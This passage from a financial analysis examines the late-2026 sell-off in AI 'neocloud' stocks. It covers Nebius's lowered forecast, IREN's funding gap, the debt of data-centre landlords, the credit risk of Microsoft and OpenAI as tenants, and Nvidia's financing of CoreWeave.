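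Analysts had expected 2026 revenue of about $3.37 billion, roughly $370 million more than the low end of Nebius's forecast. A small delay is enough to lose that much revenue. At $25 million per megawatt per year, Nebius would lose it if 60 megawatts opened three months late. At the $9.7 million that Microsoft pays IREN, the same delay would have to affect about 150 megawatts.

The partner's $325 million may have hidden a worse shortfall. Nebius set its forecast of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion before the third quarter ended. If that forecast didn't include the partner's money, ordinary revenue was now heading for less than $2.7 billion, well below the bottom of the range. Even reaching $3.0 billion required about $1.04 billion in the fourth quarter, almost 60% more than Nebius earned in the third without the partner. Four more sites had started earning revenue during the third quarter, which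 helped, but another late building could easily have caused Nebius to miss $3.0 billion.

When demand is weak, a neocloud has to cut prices to fill machines that are ready, but it can protect itself by ordering fewer chips. When a building is late, the company has to keep spending to deliver what it has promised to a waiting customer at a fixed price. Nebius raised its 2026 spending plan as its revenue slipped, which would be odd if it were short of customers. The rising prices and prepayments on its new contracts also suggest that delays caused the lower forecast.

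The two risks can combine, though. In August Nebius's management said it could immediately sell all of its planned 2027 capacity on the second-quarter terms. Waiting paid off at first, since the third-quarter contracts were better. But Nebius would have to sell any capacity it still had at the end of November in a market where The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rents. If a building due to open during the 2026 shortage is delayed, it may open in a glut. Customers who had already signed would still pay the agreed price, unless they used the delay to renegotiate or leave.

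Politics could cause further delays. Volozh wrote in his letter that Nebius did not expect the US election results to affect construction at its own sites or those of its landlords. Investors had sold neocloud shares a week earlier because they feared such an effect. But the landlords were already late before any new restrictions, so the letter was only partly reassuring.

### From $286.69 to $107.13

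Nebius's shares peaked on 18 June, well before Roundhill's fund existed. By 11 August they had lost about a third of their value. They then jumped 34% in a day on the second-quarter results, as SiliconANGLE's *Nebius shares jump 34% on continued AI infrastructure demand* (2026) reported.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Below the June high |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | $286.69 | n/a |
| 11 August | about $193 | 33% |
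| 12 August | about $259 | 10% |
| 11 November | $154.69 | 46% |
| 16 November | $107.13 | 63% |

The two August prices are estimates from the day's percentage gains and a price of $231.95 that ServerNews reported during the rally.

Nearly three quarters of the fall in Nebius's share price from June, in dollars, came before the November report, so the report can't explain most of the collapse. ServerNews reported in August that the shares were up 131% for the year, which puts their January price at about $100 or less. An investor who had bought at the start of the year still had a gain on 16 November.

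The shares fell 16.8% on Thursday 12 November, about 10% on Friday and 7.6% on Monday. The results were probably the main cause of Thursday's drop, because the shares were already down about 10% before the market opened. Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's departure the same day, which was a particular worry for Nebius because Nvidia owned part of it. By Monday the selling had little to do with Nebius, as CoreWeave also lost 6.1% that day. Roundhill's fund fell much further by 20 November, and Nebius was such a large part of the fund that Nebius shares very likely dropped below $107.13.

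Nebius and CoreWeave both reported rapid growth and said that customers would pay for much of their expansion. But CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast and promised to avoid the most expensive kind of debt, while Nebius told investors to expect results at the bottom of its range and announced a budget for 2027 nearly as large as its market value. Nebius was worth about $45 billion at $154.69 a share, and about $31 billion by Monday's close.

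Analysts cut their price targets, their estimates of where a share will trade in a year or so. D.A. Davidson cut its target from $250 to $125. Citi cut its target to $215, which was still twice Monday's closing price. The two firms read the same results, so the $90 gap between their targets must reflect a disagreement about more than one late data centre. They most likely disagree about how much Nebius will earn on the $40 billion or more it plans to spend.

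According to Phillips, Barron's found that analysts blamed the spending and saw no problem with demand. The contract terms support their view, but it depends heavily on Nebius's own account of its newest contracts. The analysts also gave that view two weeks before The Information reported the unsold servers.

Phillips also notes that Soros Fund Management held 310,000 Nebius shares at the end of June and none at the end of September. The stake was about 0.1% of the company, and the fund sold it before the October rout began.

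## IREN, former bitcoin miners and data-centre landlords

IREN, the third-largest holding in Roundhill's fund at launch, began as a bitcoin miner, as did several of the fund's smaller companies. Bitcoin miners compete to earn new coins by running warehouses full of specialised computers. The computers use so much electricity that miners had spent years securing cheap power and grid connections. When data centres with spare power became scarce, AI companies wanted those connections.

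Mining was also becoming a worse business. Bitcoin lost 46% of its value in the year to mid-August 2026, according to *Bitcoin Is Down 44% and Its Miners Are Up 90%* (Guberti, 2026). The miner Riot Platforms was spending 70% of each coin's value on producing it, up from 50% a year earlier. Mining income changes daily, whereas an AI tenant may sign a lease for 15 or 20 years, which banks will lend against. Over the same year, an exchange-traded fund of bitcoin miners' shares rose 97%, which Guberti attributes to the miners' AI deals. By August, then, investors were already valuing these companies largely on AI income that most had yet to earn.

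Switching to AI is expensive. IREN wrote down assets by $638.8 million in the financial year that ended in June, mainly because it was retiring mining machines, as Pulse 2.0's *IREN* reports. Mining still brought in more than four fifths of that year's revenue, so IREN was shutting down its main source of income before the new one was ready. Former miners can also face delays even at sites that already have power. In August Core Scientific, another former miner, was waiting for the Texas grid operator to finish a study of its Pecos site, and any delay would hold up a data centre for the chipmaker AMD.

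### Owning the chips or only the building

IREN buys GPUs, puts them in its own data centres and rents out the computing power. Applied Digital supplies only a building with power and cooling, and its tenant brings the chips. Investors treated both kinds of company as neoclouds when they sold the shares, but the two businesses earn very different amounts and face different risks.

CoreWeave pays Applied Digital about $1.83 million a year for each megawatt, according to *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Carries $11 Billion In CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Exposure* (Scott, 2026). Microsoft pays IREN $9.7 million for a megawatt with chips included. If new chips make the old ones nearly worthless, IREN bears the loss once its contracts end, while Applied Digital's tenant still owes rent on the building.

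Landlords are more exposed to interest rates because they repay their debts over a much longer period. The mortgage formula used earlier for chips also works for buildings. Suppose a landlord borrows the full cost of a building, at $15 million a megawatt (about what IREN pays), and repays it in equal instalments over a 15-year lease.

| Borrowing rate | Who borrowed at about this rate in 2026 | Yearly payment per megawatt | Left over from $1.83 million of rent |
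|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | Cipher Digital, for an Amazon building | $1.57 million | $0.26 million |
| 7% | Applied Digital, for a CoreWeave building | $1.65 million | $0.18 million |
| 9.25% | Developers of a CoreWeave building in Virginia | $1.89 million | −$0.06 million |

Raising the interest rate from 7% to 9.25% increases the landlord's payments by about 15%. Payments on the five-year chip loan in the earlier example rose by that much only when the rate went from 9% to 15%. Landlords can tolerate a small shortfall because the building should still be worth something after 15 years, but their profit depends heavily on borrowing at low rates.

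### IREN's results

IREN now earns most of its revenue from AI. In July to September, $200 million of its $228 million revenue came from AI and the rest from bitcoin, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*. AI revenue was $71 million the quarter before. Much of the increase came from Horizon 1, a new data centre, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026).

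The net loss was $263 million, down from $684 million in the previous quarter, which included large write-downs. The loss per share was 66 cents, compared with the 48 cents analysts had expected. Adjusted EBITDA was $66 million, so depreciation, interest and other items came to about $330 million, more than the quarter's revenue.

Customers were still signing contracts with IREN. Its backlog rose 22% in three months to $20.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026). That increase implies almost $4 billion of new contracts. Contracts with Microsoft for $9.7 billion and Nvidia for $3.4 billion make up nearly two thirds of the backlog if both still count in full.

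IREN's first data hall for Microsoft started up during the quarter. The company had $1 billion of annual recurring revenue in operation and aimed to have more than $4 billion by January 2027. It warned that this might slip to February because of a customer's design change and suppliers' schedules. A month's delay on the remaining $3 billion would postpone about $250 million of revenue, more than IREN earned in the quarter, though customers would still owe the money.

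Paying for the expansion was the harder problem. The Energy Mag reports that IREN ended its financial year with $14 billion available in cash, agreed chip loans and customer prepayments. That included the $2.4 billion loan at 9% for customers without investment-grade ratings, which covers 90% of the cost of the chips. *IREN Sinks 15%, CoreWeave Tumbles 14% as Neocloud Stocks Backtrack Monday's Rally* (Moadel, 2026) reports that IREN still had $6 billion of planned spending without funding in late November. Daniel Roberts, IREN's co-chief executive, told analysts on 5 November that investors used to ask how big a contract was, but now asked "whether it can be delivered, financed and run at a profit".

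### Less debt, but a bigger fall

IREN's shares reached a 2026 high of roughly $70. After falling 18% on 20 November, they were 83% below that high. On Monday 23 November Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and neocloud shares jumped. IREN gained about 24%, then fell 15% to $12.46 by midday on Tuesday.

Moadel was puzzled that IREN, the company with the least debt, was falling hardest. Its fall on Tuesday was similar to CoreWeave's 14% and Nebius's 13%, but it had done worse than both between early September and mid-November. Its net debt (debt minus cash) of $4 billion also looks small beside CoreWeave's $46.9 billion.

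IREN was much smaller, though. Its quarterly loss per share implies about 400 million shares, so the company was worth about $5 billion on 24 November.

| | Value of the shares, midday on 24 November | Debt | Debt for each $1 of share value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IREN | about $5 billion | $4 billion after subtracting cash | $0.80 |
| CoreWeave | about $24 billion | $46.9 billion before subtracting cash | $2.00 |
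| Nebius | about $25 billion | $6.6 billion after subtracting cash | $0.27 |

Relative to market value, IREN had less debt than CoreWeave but about three times as much as Nebius. The fall in IREN's share price accounts for some of this, because a lower market value raises the ratio even if debt stays the same. The share counts are estimates, and the debt figures for CoreWeave and Nebius are from the end of September.

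IREN's shareholders probably worried more about the money it still had to raise than about its existing debt. The company had $6 billion of unfunded spending, which was more than it was worth. Nebius had a funding gap of $8.5 billion in the middle case for its 2027 plan, about a third of its value. The two figures may cover different periods, but they make it less surprising that investors sold IREN so heavily even though its debt was fairly modest and its backlog was growing.

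### Who stands behind the rent

Lenders to a data-centre landlord care most about who has promised to pay the rent, which is sometimes a richer company than the one using the building.

| Company | Business | AI tenant | Lease | Who backs the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | Former miner, now a landlord | AMD | 15 years, 530 megawatts, more than $14 billion | AMD |
| Cipher Digital | Former miner, now a landlord | Amazon | 15 years | Amazon |
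| TeraWulf | Former miner, now a landlord | Anthropic | 20 years, 401 megawatts, about $19 billion | Google, for the first years |
| Hut 8 | Miner and landlord | Fluidstack, a neocloud | 15 years, 245 megawatts, about $7 billion | Google |
| Galaxy Digital | Cryptocurrency firm and landlord | CoreWeave | 15 years, 800 megawatts of power | CoreWeave |

The Hut 8 and Galaxy leases are the ones the companies announced in 2025. The TeraWulf details come from Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), a market note written by AI, so they deserve some caution. According to the note, Google guarantees Anthropic's rent until Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects around 2028.

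Debt prices from June show that lenders worried little about weaker tenants. Cipher Digital was selling $810 million of bonds at 6.25% for a building in West Texas with Amazon as the tenant (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*). The same week, Applied Digital borrowed at 7% for a building that CoreWeave would rent. Amazon is one of the safest borrowers in the world and CoreWeave is rated well below investment grade, yet the difference in interest rates was only three quarters of a percentage point.

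The gap was much wider by about late September. Developers including an affiliate of the investment firm Blue Owl sold $1.1 billion of five-year bonds for a data centre near Richmond, Virginia, with CoreWeave as the only tenant. The yield was 9.25%, about 2.7 percentage points above other bonds with the same rating, according to 赵 in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*. S&P rated the bonds three steps below investment grade and cited dependence on one weak tenant as a key risk.

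### From CoreWeave's rent to a landlord's bonds

CoreWeave has agreed to pay $2.94 billion over 15 years for the Richmond building's 76 megawatts, or $196 million a year. Interest on the bonds is about $100 million a year, which the owners can easily cover as long as CoreWeave pays, though CoreWeave's own unsecured bonds later fell to distressed prices.

But the bonds fall due in 2031, and the building won't open until 2027 or 2028. Three or four years of rent would leave the owners perhaps $300 million to $400 million after interest, before any running costs. They would then have to refinance at least $700 million. CoreWeave's 9.75% notes fall due in October 2031, so the tenant and its landlord may be looking for new lenders in the same year. If lenders still doubted CoreWeave, the landlord would have to pay more to borrow.

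If CoreWeave stopped paying, the owners would need another tenant. Applied Digital's hyperscaler tenants pay about $1.66 million a megawatt, and at that rate the Richmond building would earn $126 million a year. This would cover the interest but leave little for repaying the debt. The bondholders' losses would depend on how long the building stood empty, which could be a long time in a glut of computing power.

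Applied Digital depends more on CoreWeave, which rents all 400 megawatts of its Polaris Forge 1 campus in North Dakota. The lease is worth about $11 billion over 15 years, or 30% of the rent Applied Digital had under contract at the end of May. The other 70% comes from investment-grade hyperscalers, so Applied Digital could keep most of its contracted rent even if it lost CoreWeave, its riskiest tenant.

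Under the lease, a tenant that leaves early owes all the remaining rent, but this protection would be worth much less in a bankruptcy. US law limits a landlord's claim for a broken lease to between one and three years' rent, so Applied Digital could claim at most about $2.2 billion, and it would have to compete with other unsecured creditors for the money. It may get more protection from a change CoreWeave made in March 2026, when CoreWeave moved parts of two of the leases to a subsidiary rated A3, well inside investment grade, and guaranteed them itself. The subsidiary might be able to keep paying rent even if CoreWeave could not.

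For now, Applied Digital's own finances are tighter than its tenant's troubles would suggest. In the quarter to the end of August, it collected $65.8 million of base rent. Its interest, including interest on buildings under construction, and preferred dividends came to about $171 million, 2.6 times as much. Polaris Forge 1 would bring in about $183 million a quarter with all 400 megawatts running, but only 250 megawatts are running from September to November, and they bring in about $114 million. On 2 November Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, said the company still had to fund about 800 megawatts over the next 12 months. At $15 million a megawatt, that is $12 billion.

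### Was expensive debt only CoreWeave's problem?

There is a reasonable argument that it was. The yields of 15% and 16% applied to CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, and a landlord that borrows against a building let to Amazon doesn't need unsecured debt. IREN had agreed its chip loans at about 7% and 9% before the rout. According to *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal* (Coen, 2026), Blue Owl was preparing on 19 November, the day before the worst of the selling, to sell $513 million of mortgage bonds to buy a new data centre in Virginia that Amazon rents. It had not yet sold the bonds, but it clearly expected to find buyers.

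A deal from September fits this argument less easily. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reported that CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer lenders big concessions to finance it. Even a tenant with Meta's excellent credit was no longer enough to get a weaker developer an easy loan.

The Australian neocloud Firmus shelved its share sale before CoreWeave's bonds began their steep fall on 13 October, so that fall can't have been the reason. Phillips and Peck count Firmus among a string of delayed listings and think investors were uncomfortable with the prices. Investors may have been willing to buy Firmus shares at a lower price, but the postponement still left the company without the money from the sale.

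The CleanSpark, Richmond bond and Firmus episodes all came before CoreWeave's worst week, so money was already getting harder to raise across the sector. The problem was probably so visible at CoreWeave because it needed the most money. Its fall then made lenders and shareholders more nervous about the other companies. *Coreweave, Iren, Nebius brechen ein* (Voss, 2026) describes CoreWeave as the first domino, with IREN and Nebius falling as investors asked whether any neocloud could earn enough to repay its debts.

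The companies also share lenders. Blue Owl helped lead IREN's 9% loan, and its affiliate was behind the Richmond project. Funds like Blue Owl's provide private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that called CoreWeave's October fall one of the clearest market tests of private credit's role in AI. If a private credit fund lost money on one neocloud, it might lend less to the next, even if that company's customers were sound.

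### How the losses spread

If CoreWeave failed, Applied Digital, Galaxy Digital and the Richmond bondholders would all lose rent. So would Core Scientific, another of CoreWeave's data-centre landlords, which CoreWeave tried and failed to buy in 2025. Its failure was still only a risk in November, when CoreWeave's revenue was growing quickly and lenders would still lend against its contracts.

Higher funding costs, which could hurt companies even if nobody defaulted, did more harm in the autumn. They mainly threatened companies that still had a lot to build, such as IREN and Applied Digital. A landlord with a finished building and a fixed-rate loan would face little risk from them until the loan came due.

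On the worst days, though, investors paid little attention to such differences. Applied Digital depends on CoreWeave for 30% of its contracted rent and Cipher Digital leases to Amazon, yet on 20 November both fell further than CoreWeave. Many shareholders were apparently selling any stock that looked like AI infrastructure.

The companies' share prices diverged more over longer periods. By midday on 24 November, CoreWeave was down 42% for the year, while Nebius was still up 2%.

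When investors sell neocloud stocks as a group, they can still do lasting damage to a company that needs to raise money by issuing shares. At its early-September price of about $39, IREN could have raised the $6 billion it still needed by issuing about 150 million shares. At $12.46, it would have had to issue about 480 million, more than it already had outstanding.

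## The customers and suppliers behind the contracts

A handful of customers account for most of the neoclouds' contract backlogs. Microsoft and Meta can pay with profits from their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop AI models, have relied heavily on money from investors, some of which also sell them chips or computing.

### Who has promised to pay

The table lists the largest contracts that the companies or the press have disclosed. The values are totals at signing, and customers have already paid part of what they owe on some contracts.

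| Customer | Supplier | Value | Date or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Nscale | about $23 billion | several agreements by November 2025 |
| Microsoft | Nebius | $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | IREN | $9.7 billion | November 2025, five years |
| Meta | CoreWeave | $14.2 billion and $21 billion | 2025 and 2026 |
| Meta | Nebius | about $3 billion and up to $27 billion | 2025 and 2026 |
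| OpenAI | CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion | three contracts in 2025 |
| Anthropic | TeraWulf, for a building only | about $19 billion | 20 years |
| Nvidia | IREN | $3.4 billion | five years |

By November 2025, Microsoft had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds, according to Introl's *Microsoft's $60B Neocloud Bet*, which cites Bloomberg. Its agreements with Nscale include $14 billion for a site in Texas, BeBeez reports. Meta's contracts total about $65 billion if the larger of its Nebius deals reaches its maximum value. OpenAI's three contracts with CoreWeave are worth no more than about a sixth of CoreWeave's backlog, though OpenAI may have signed others since.

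Anthropic must also spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026). Some of that money could reach neoclouds indirectly. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave* explains that Microsoft wanted Nebius's chips for its own teams so that it could rent out its own data centres to customers.

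### Microsoft and OpenAI as tenants

Microsoft earned $36.6 billion in the three months to September, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Its contract with IREN costs $1.94 billion a year, or about five days' profit. If rents halve, Microsoft will be paying above the market rate but can easily afford it. Microsoft rather than IREN therefore bears the risk of falling rents for five years.

An AI laboratory bears the risk of falling rents only as long as it can pay. Suppose a laboratory fails while it still owes a neocloud $1 billion a year for four years, and rents have dropped by 40% since it signed the contract. Even if the neocloud finds a new tenant the same day, it loses $400 million a year, or $1.6 billion in total. If rents have not dropped, it loses very little.

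The neocloud's expected loss therefore depends on whether the two events tend to happen together. Suppose the laboratory has a 20% chance of failing and rents have a 50% chance of dropping by 40%. If the two are unrelated, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1.6 billion, or $160 million. If the laboratory fails only when rents drop, the expected loss doubles to $320 million. Bankers call this kind of link wrong-way risk. The higher figure is probably more accurate, because weak demand for AI would cause both events. A struggling laboratory might also ask for a lower price instead of going bankrupt, and a neocloud without other tenants would find it hard to refuse.

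Microsoft also depends partly on the laboratories. By the end of September, its customers had contracted to pay it $677 billion. In January 2026, when the total was slightly smaller, Microsoft told investors that about 45% of it came from OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would still owe the neoclouds their rent, but it would have much less reason to sign new contracts with them.

### Why neocloud shares fell on 30 October

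Microsoft and Alphabet both published results on 28 October. Two days later, CoreWeave fell 11% and Nebius 9%. *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%* (Moadel, 2026) attributes the falls to fears about how much computing the hyperscalers would keep renting.

Microsoft's capital spending for the quarter was $45.2 billion, up 30% from a year earlier, but analysts had expected $50.67 billion, according to 凤凰网's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). The company also lowered its spending forecast for the year from $175 billion to about $170 billion. An investor in CoreWeave could easily see that as a big customer starting to cut back.

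But Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, blamed the lower spending forecast on late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Microsoft counts some long leases as capital spending, so its reported spending falls when a supplier finishes a site late. Business Insider traced the delays to neoclouds, and the lost deliveries accounted for the $5 billion cut in the forecast, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Investors were apparently selling neocloud shares partly because of a shortfall that neoclouds had caused. Construction delays also hurt the neoclouds, as Nebius's results soon confirmed, but they don't mean that customers want less capacity.

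Hood expected Microsoft to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter and said spending growth would speed up in the first half of 2027. Accounts differ on which year the $170 billion covers. Herrera gives it as calendar 2026, while 金融界's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长* (2026) implies the financial year ending in June 2027. Herrera must be right, because spending $170 billion over the financial year would mean a slowdown, from more than $95 billion in July to December to only about $75 billion in January to June.

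Alphabet's results worried investors for the opposite reason. It spent a record $51.4 billion in the quarter, and its free cash flow, the cash left after that spending, was minus $9.1 billion, even though its cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). It sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, and its plan for 2026 required another $63 billion to $73 billion of spending in the last three months of the year (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet lost more than $500 billion of market value. Its commitments, some of which run past 2031, had reached $1.08 trillion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Meta's free cash flow had also turned negative.

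Investors sold neocloud stocks both when one hyperscaler spent less than expected and when another spent more than it took in. The two worries are compatible because neoclouds need the hyperscalers to keep spending for years, and the hyperscalers' shareholders were becoming less willing to let them.

The pattern of selling had also changed since the start of the month. On 8 October CoreWeave lost 7%, Nebius 6% and Oracle 5%, while a fund of cloud-computing shares lost only 0.9%. Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*, took this as a sign that borrowing was the problem and that demand for cloud services was holding up. On 30 October the software companies Cloudflare and Snowflake fell 12% and 9%, and heavy borrowing to buy chips cannot explain those losses.

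### Will Microsoft stop renting?

On 6 November CNBC reported that Microsoft was deciding which of at least six neoclouds to keep: CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN, Lambda, Nscale and Chronoscale. According to *Microsoft recorta neoclouds* (Blanco, 2026), one of CNBC's sources said Microsoft wanted to prioritise its own data centres. Microsoft replied that it would keep using a mix of its own sites, leased buildings and outside partners. Neocloud shares rose that day despite the report.

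In the months before November, Microsoft let a large computing rental from Oracle lapse and switched off the capacity because the older Nvidia chips no longer met its needs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Oracle responded that other customers were renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20% above the original price. If so, Oracle may have lost little, but that depended on other customers wanting old chips.

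Microsoft's dealings with Nscale are harder to interpret. Microsoft pulled out of a planned site in Essex, and *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) links the decision to electricity grid delays. Darren Hardman, who runs Microsoft in Britain and Ireland, also told CNBC that it had to do with Nscale's access to power. Some coverage said Microsoft had not renewed a contract with Nscale in Texas. But Reuters reported that Microsoft had declined an optional 700 megawatts and kept its existing agreement, according to *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026).

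OpenAI had been in talks to use Nscale's site at Narvik, Norway, but never signed, and in April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips there, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). During a shortage, a neocloud that loses an AI laboratory as a prospective tenant can end up with a much safer tenant.

Microsoft was short of computing capacity for most of the year. In June it turned to Amazon, its biggest cloud rival, for capacity to run its programming site GitHub (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*). In July it was giving chips to its own Copilot assistant ahead of paying cloud customers, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). At the end of October Hood told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

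Microsoft was so short of computing that it was unlikely to abandon suppliers who could deliver. However, it was quickly filling its own buildings, with about 75% of its capital spending going on chips and other short-lived equipment, up from 50% a year earlier. Once that equipment caught up with demand, renting less would be the obvious way to save. Its $60 billion of neocloud contracts came to $12 billion a year over five years, against $170 billion of capital spending in 2026. Nebius or IREN would find it hard to replace Microsoft as a customer, even though Microsoft could replace their capacity without much strain.

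The contracts already signed are fairly safe from this. IREN's agreement excludes Microsoft's usual right to cancel without cause, and Microsoft has the money to pay. The threat is to renewals around 2030 and to new contracts, which neoclouds need to fill the sites they are building in 2027. Blanco cites an industry count of 323 neoclouds. If Microsoft wants fewer suppliers, most of them have little chance of being chosen.

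### Can OpenAI keep paying?

*The Wall Street Journal* found that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, points out that annualised revenue is an informal measure, which projects a company's revenue from a quarter, a month or even a day over a full year. OpenAI would not explain how it calculates its figure.

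Two flat months mattered more for OpenAI than they would for most companies, because its revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters and its spending plans assumed similar growth would continue. Its operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last almost three years at the same rate.

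That should be enough to pay CoreWeave for now, but OpenAI's larger commitments are a problem. In the investment newsletter *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI*, Sharp (2026) puts OpenAI's promised spending on computing and data centres at about $750 billion up to 2030. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. OpenAI can meet those promises only if its revenue grows very fast or investors keep funding the shortfall. It was already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering both the amount and the valuation it wanted.

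CoreWeave's shares fell 12% on 4 December, when the *Journal*'s findings came out. Investors were also reacting to Jensen Huang's appearance before a Senate committee the previous day, so OpenAI was not the only cause of the fall. The revenue was flat in October and November, which was too late to have caused the collapse that started on 7 October, although some investors may have suspected a slowdown.

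The flat revenue has two explanations, with different consequences for neoclouds. The *Journal*'s sources attributed much of it to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Google, whose new Neon model was gaining users, runs its models largely on its own chips in its own data centers, so a customer who moves from OpenAI to Google may take work away from a neocloud even if total AI use keeps growing.

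In BNN Bloomberg's *AI sell-off puts neocloud financing in focus* (2026), portfolio manager Dan Niles argued that a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed their combined revenue growth and widened their losses, and that cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were adding to the pressure. OpenAI's results fit that account. But OpenAI also told Forlini that annualised revenue from its business customers had doubled in the third quarter, so the price war had not stopped growth everywhere, at least by September.

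Anthropic looks much more secure. It raised $81 billion in its public offering, and on 4 December its shares were still 45% above the offering price. Its commitment to Microsoft averages about $7 billion a year, and the money raised could cover payments at that rate for more than a decade, although Anthropic has other suppliers to pay. Between October and December, Anthropic became a safer customer for the neoclouds that rent to it, and OpenAI probably became a riskier one.

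### What cheaper tokens do to a chip's earnings

AI companies charge for text by the token. Let p be the price of a million tokens, T the number of millions of tokens that customers buy, and g the GPU hours needed to produce a million tokens. The AI company's revenue is p × T, and it needs g × T hours of computing. Its revenue for each GPU hour is

(p × T) / (g × T) = p / g

Higher use means the AI company needs more chips, but it does not raise what each hour of computing earns, which depends on the price and on how efficiently the chips produce tokens.

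The table starts from 100 units of revenue and 100 GPU hours, and then halves the price of a token.

| Why the price halves | Change in use | Revenue | GPU hours needed | Revenue per GPU hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price war, no gain in efficiency | up 50% | 75 | 150 | 0.50 |
| Price war, no gain in efficiency | triples | 150 | 300 | 0.50 |
| Each token needs half the computing | up 50% | 75 | 75 | 1.00 |
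| Each token needs half the computing | triples | 150 | 150 | 1.00 |

A price war among the laboratories helps neoclouds at first, because customers use more and the laboratories need more chips. But the laboratories pay for those chips out of a shrinking margin, and eventually they have to raise more money, bargain for lower rents or cut back. Greater efficiency leaves each hour of computing as valuable as before, but a doubling of efficiency raises demand for chips only if use more than doubles.

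The falling token prices that Berman cited could reflect efficiency or discounting, and the published figures do not separate the two. Rents rose in the first half of 2026, which suggests that use was growing faster than efficiency. OpenAI's flat revenue suggests that by the autumn any increase in its customers' use at most offset lower prices.

Open-weight models take revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, but a company that runs one needs to rent GPUs and can rent them directly from a neocloud. Nebius, which has a growing list of software customers, would lose less from a shift to open-weight models than a provider that depends on one laboratory.

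### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and customer

In circular financing, a supplier funds or guarantees customers that then buy its products. Nvidia and CoreWeave have disclosed enough for readers to follow one example.

In September 2025 CoreWeave told the SEC that Nvidia had agreed that, until April 2032, it would buy computing capacity CoreWeave could not sell to anyone else. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion. In January 2026 Nvidia also bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares at $87.20 each.

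CoreWeave could spend the $2 billion from Nvidia on new servers. If lenders supplied 70% of the cost, CoreWeave could order about $6.7 billion worth, and much of that money would go to Nvidia for the chips. Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers the chips, and the $2 billion does not reduce that revenue because Nvidia records the CoreWeave shares it bought as an investment. CoreWeave spreads the cost of the servers over six years.

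If Meta or OpenAI then rents the machines, CoreWeave's income comes from outside the arrangement. If nobody does, Nvidia has to rent them under the 2025 agreement, and CoreWeave's income comes from the company that sold it the chips. Someone looking only at the two companies' sales would see healthy demand in either case.

Nvidia's support moves some losses from CoreWeave's investors to Nvidia's. When CoreWeave traded at $40 in November, the shares Nvidia had bought were worth about $920 million, less than half of what it paid. Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity mainly protects CoreWeave's lenders, since Nvidia has excellent credit and will pay for some of the idle machines. But the promise covers $6.3 billion over six and a half years, a little under $1 billion a year, and CoreWeave expects revenue of at least $13 billion in 2026. In a severe glut, CoreWeave's shareholders and unsecured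 lenders would still take most of the loss.

Nvidia can afford the shares and the promise, which together come to $8.3 billion, about 7% of its revenue in a single quarter. But it would have to pay for idle chips just when customers were ordering fewer new ones. Its shareholders would also want to know how many past sales had depended on this kind of help. The very large financing plan that Nvidia proposed in the autumn would have increased that dependence.

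There is a reasonable case for these deals. Makers of cars and aircraft have financed their customers for decades, and a supplier knows better than a bank what its product is worth. Nvidia's contract with IREN is unlikely to be a way of inventing sales. At the price of IREN's Dell order, a megawatt of servers costs $29 million, and Nvidia receives only part of that. It has agreed to pay IREN more than $90 million in rent for each megawatt over five years. Nvidia would not pay that much just to sell chips, so it presumably needs the computing for its research, as it says.

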